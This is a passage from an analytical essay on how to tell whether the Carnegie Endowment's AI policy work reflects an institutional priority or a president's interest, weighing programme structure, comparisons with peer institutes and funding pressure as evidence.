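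Carnegie could also give AI its own programme, as it did with climate under Cuéllar. That would protect the work somewhat, since a president who wanted to end it would have to close a programme publicly instead of letting a few contracts lapse. The work might last just as well spread across several programmes, but the directors for Asia, nuclear policy and American statecraft would each have to spend some of their own budgets on it. To see whether they were doing so, one could start by looking for more articles like Prescott's.

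More publications on AI from Carnegie will prove little by themselves, because the break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses in training at OpenAI gave every institute a reason to write about loss of control. Carnegie's output has to be compared with that of similar institutes, as in the invented example. A quieter period would provide better evidence. If other institutes return to their old subjects while Carnegie keeps its AI staff, the reason lies within Carnegie. A poor year for fundraising would provide even better evidence, because Carnegie would have to choose what to cut.

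Haines's own views will affect how to interpret what happens to Carnegie's AI work. If she cares a great deal about AI, the work will probably continue, but that could be because a second president was interested in it. If she opposes the work and it disappears, presidents decide more than Carnegie's habits would suggest. The strongest evidence that the priority belongs to the institution would be directors continuing to hire for AI work under a president who pays it little attention.
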